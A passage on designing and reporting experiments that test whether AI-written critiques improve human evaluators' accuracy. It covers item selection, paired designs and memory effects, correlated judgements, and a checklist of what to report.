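| Hard only, paired | 25% | 120 | 240 |

The last two rows cover the case where 60% of the items are so easy that everyone gets them right. To produce the same overall gain of five points, critiques must raise accuracy on the other 40% from 50% to 62.5%. This larger difference is much easier to detect. At 40 minutes each, 240 judgements take 160 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the unpaired comparison with all items.

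A trial that drops all the easy items would miss any harm that false critiques do on them, so it should keep some as a check. The researcher should also use a pilot with other evaluators to choose the hard items, and multiply the gain on those items by 0.4 to estimate the effect on ordinary work.

A paired comparison is strongest when the same person judges the same item twice, but that person may remember the item. The study of brain aneurysms left at least four weeks between the two readings and gave AI help with half of the scans in each session. The study of brain tumours left three weeks and always put the AI-assisted reading first, so that any memory of the case would help the unassisted reading. This order makes a gain from AI more convincing, but the doctors' practice at the task also favoured the unassisted reading, which could hide a real benefit.

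Judgements by the same person, or about the same document, are not fully independent. If 45 evaluators in each group make 20 judgements each, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, each group's 900 judgements carry as much information as about 460 independent ones. Miller found a much larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Recruiting many evaluators for a few items each is therefore better than recruiting a few evaluators for many items.

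### What to report

A reader can separate time savings from higher accuracy only if the researchers state:

- what the clock counted, how they treated breaks, and the average and median times in each group
- which time limits they set, how many evaluators each limit cut off, and how pay depended on speed and accuracy
- whether the same people worked with and without critiques, and in what order
- accuracy in each group at each time, with its uncertainty, and whether unassisted accuracy was still rising at the longest time
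- the accuracy of unassisted evaluators with extra time, of several evaluators at equal cost, and of the AI alone on the same items
- who or what determined the right answers, and whether the critic played any part
- the share of flawed items that evaluators caught and the share of sound items they wrongly rejected, with separate figures for items on which the AI was wrong
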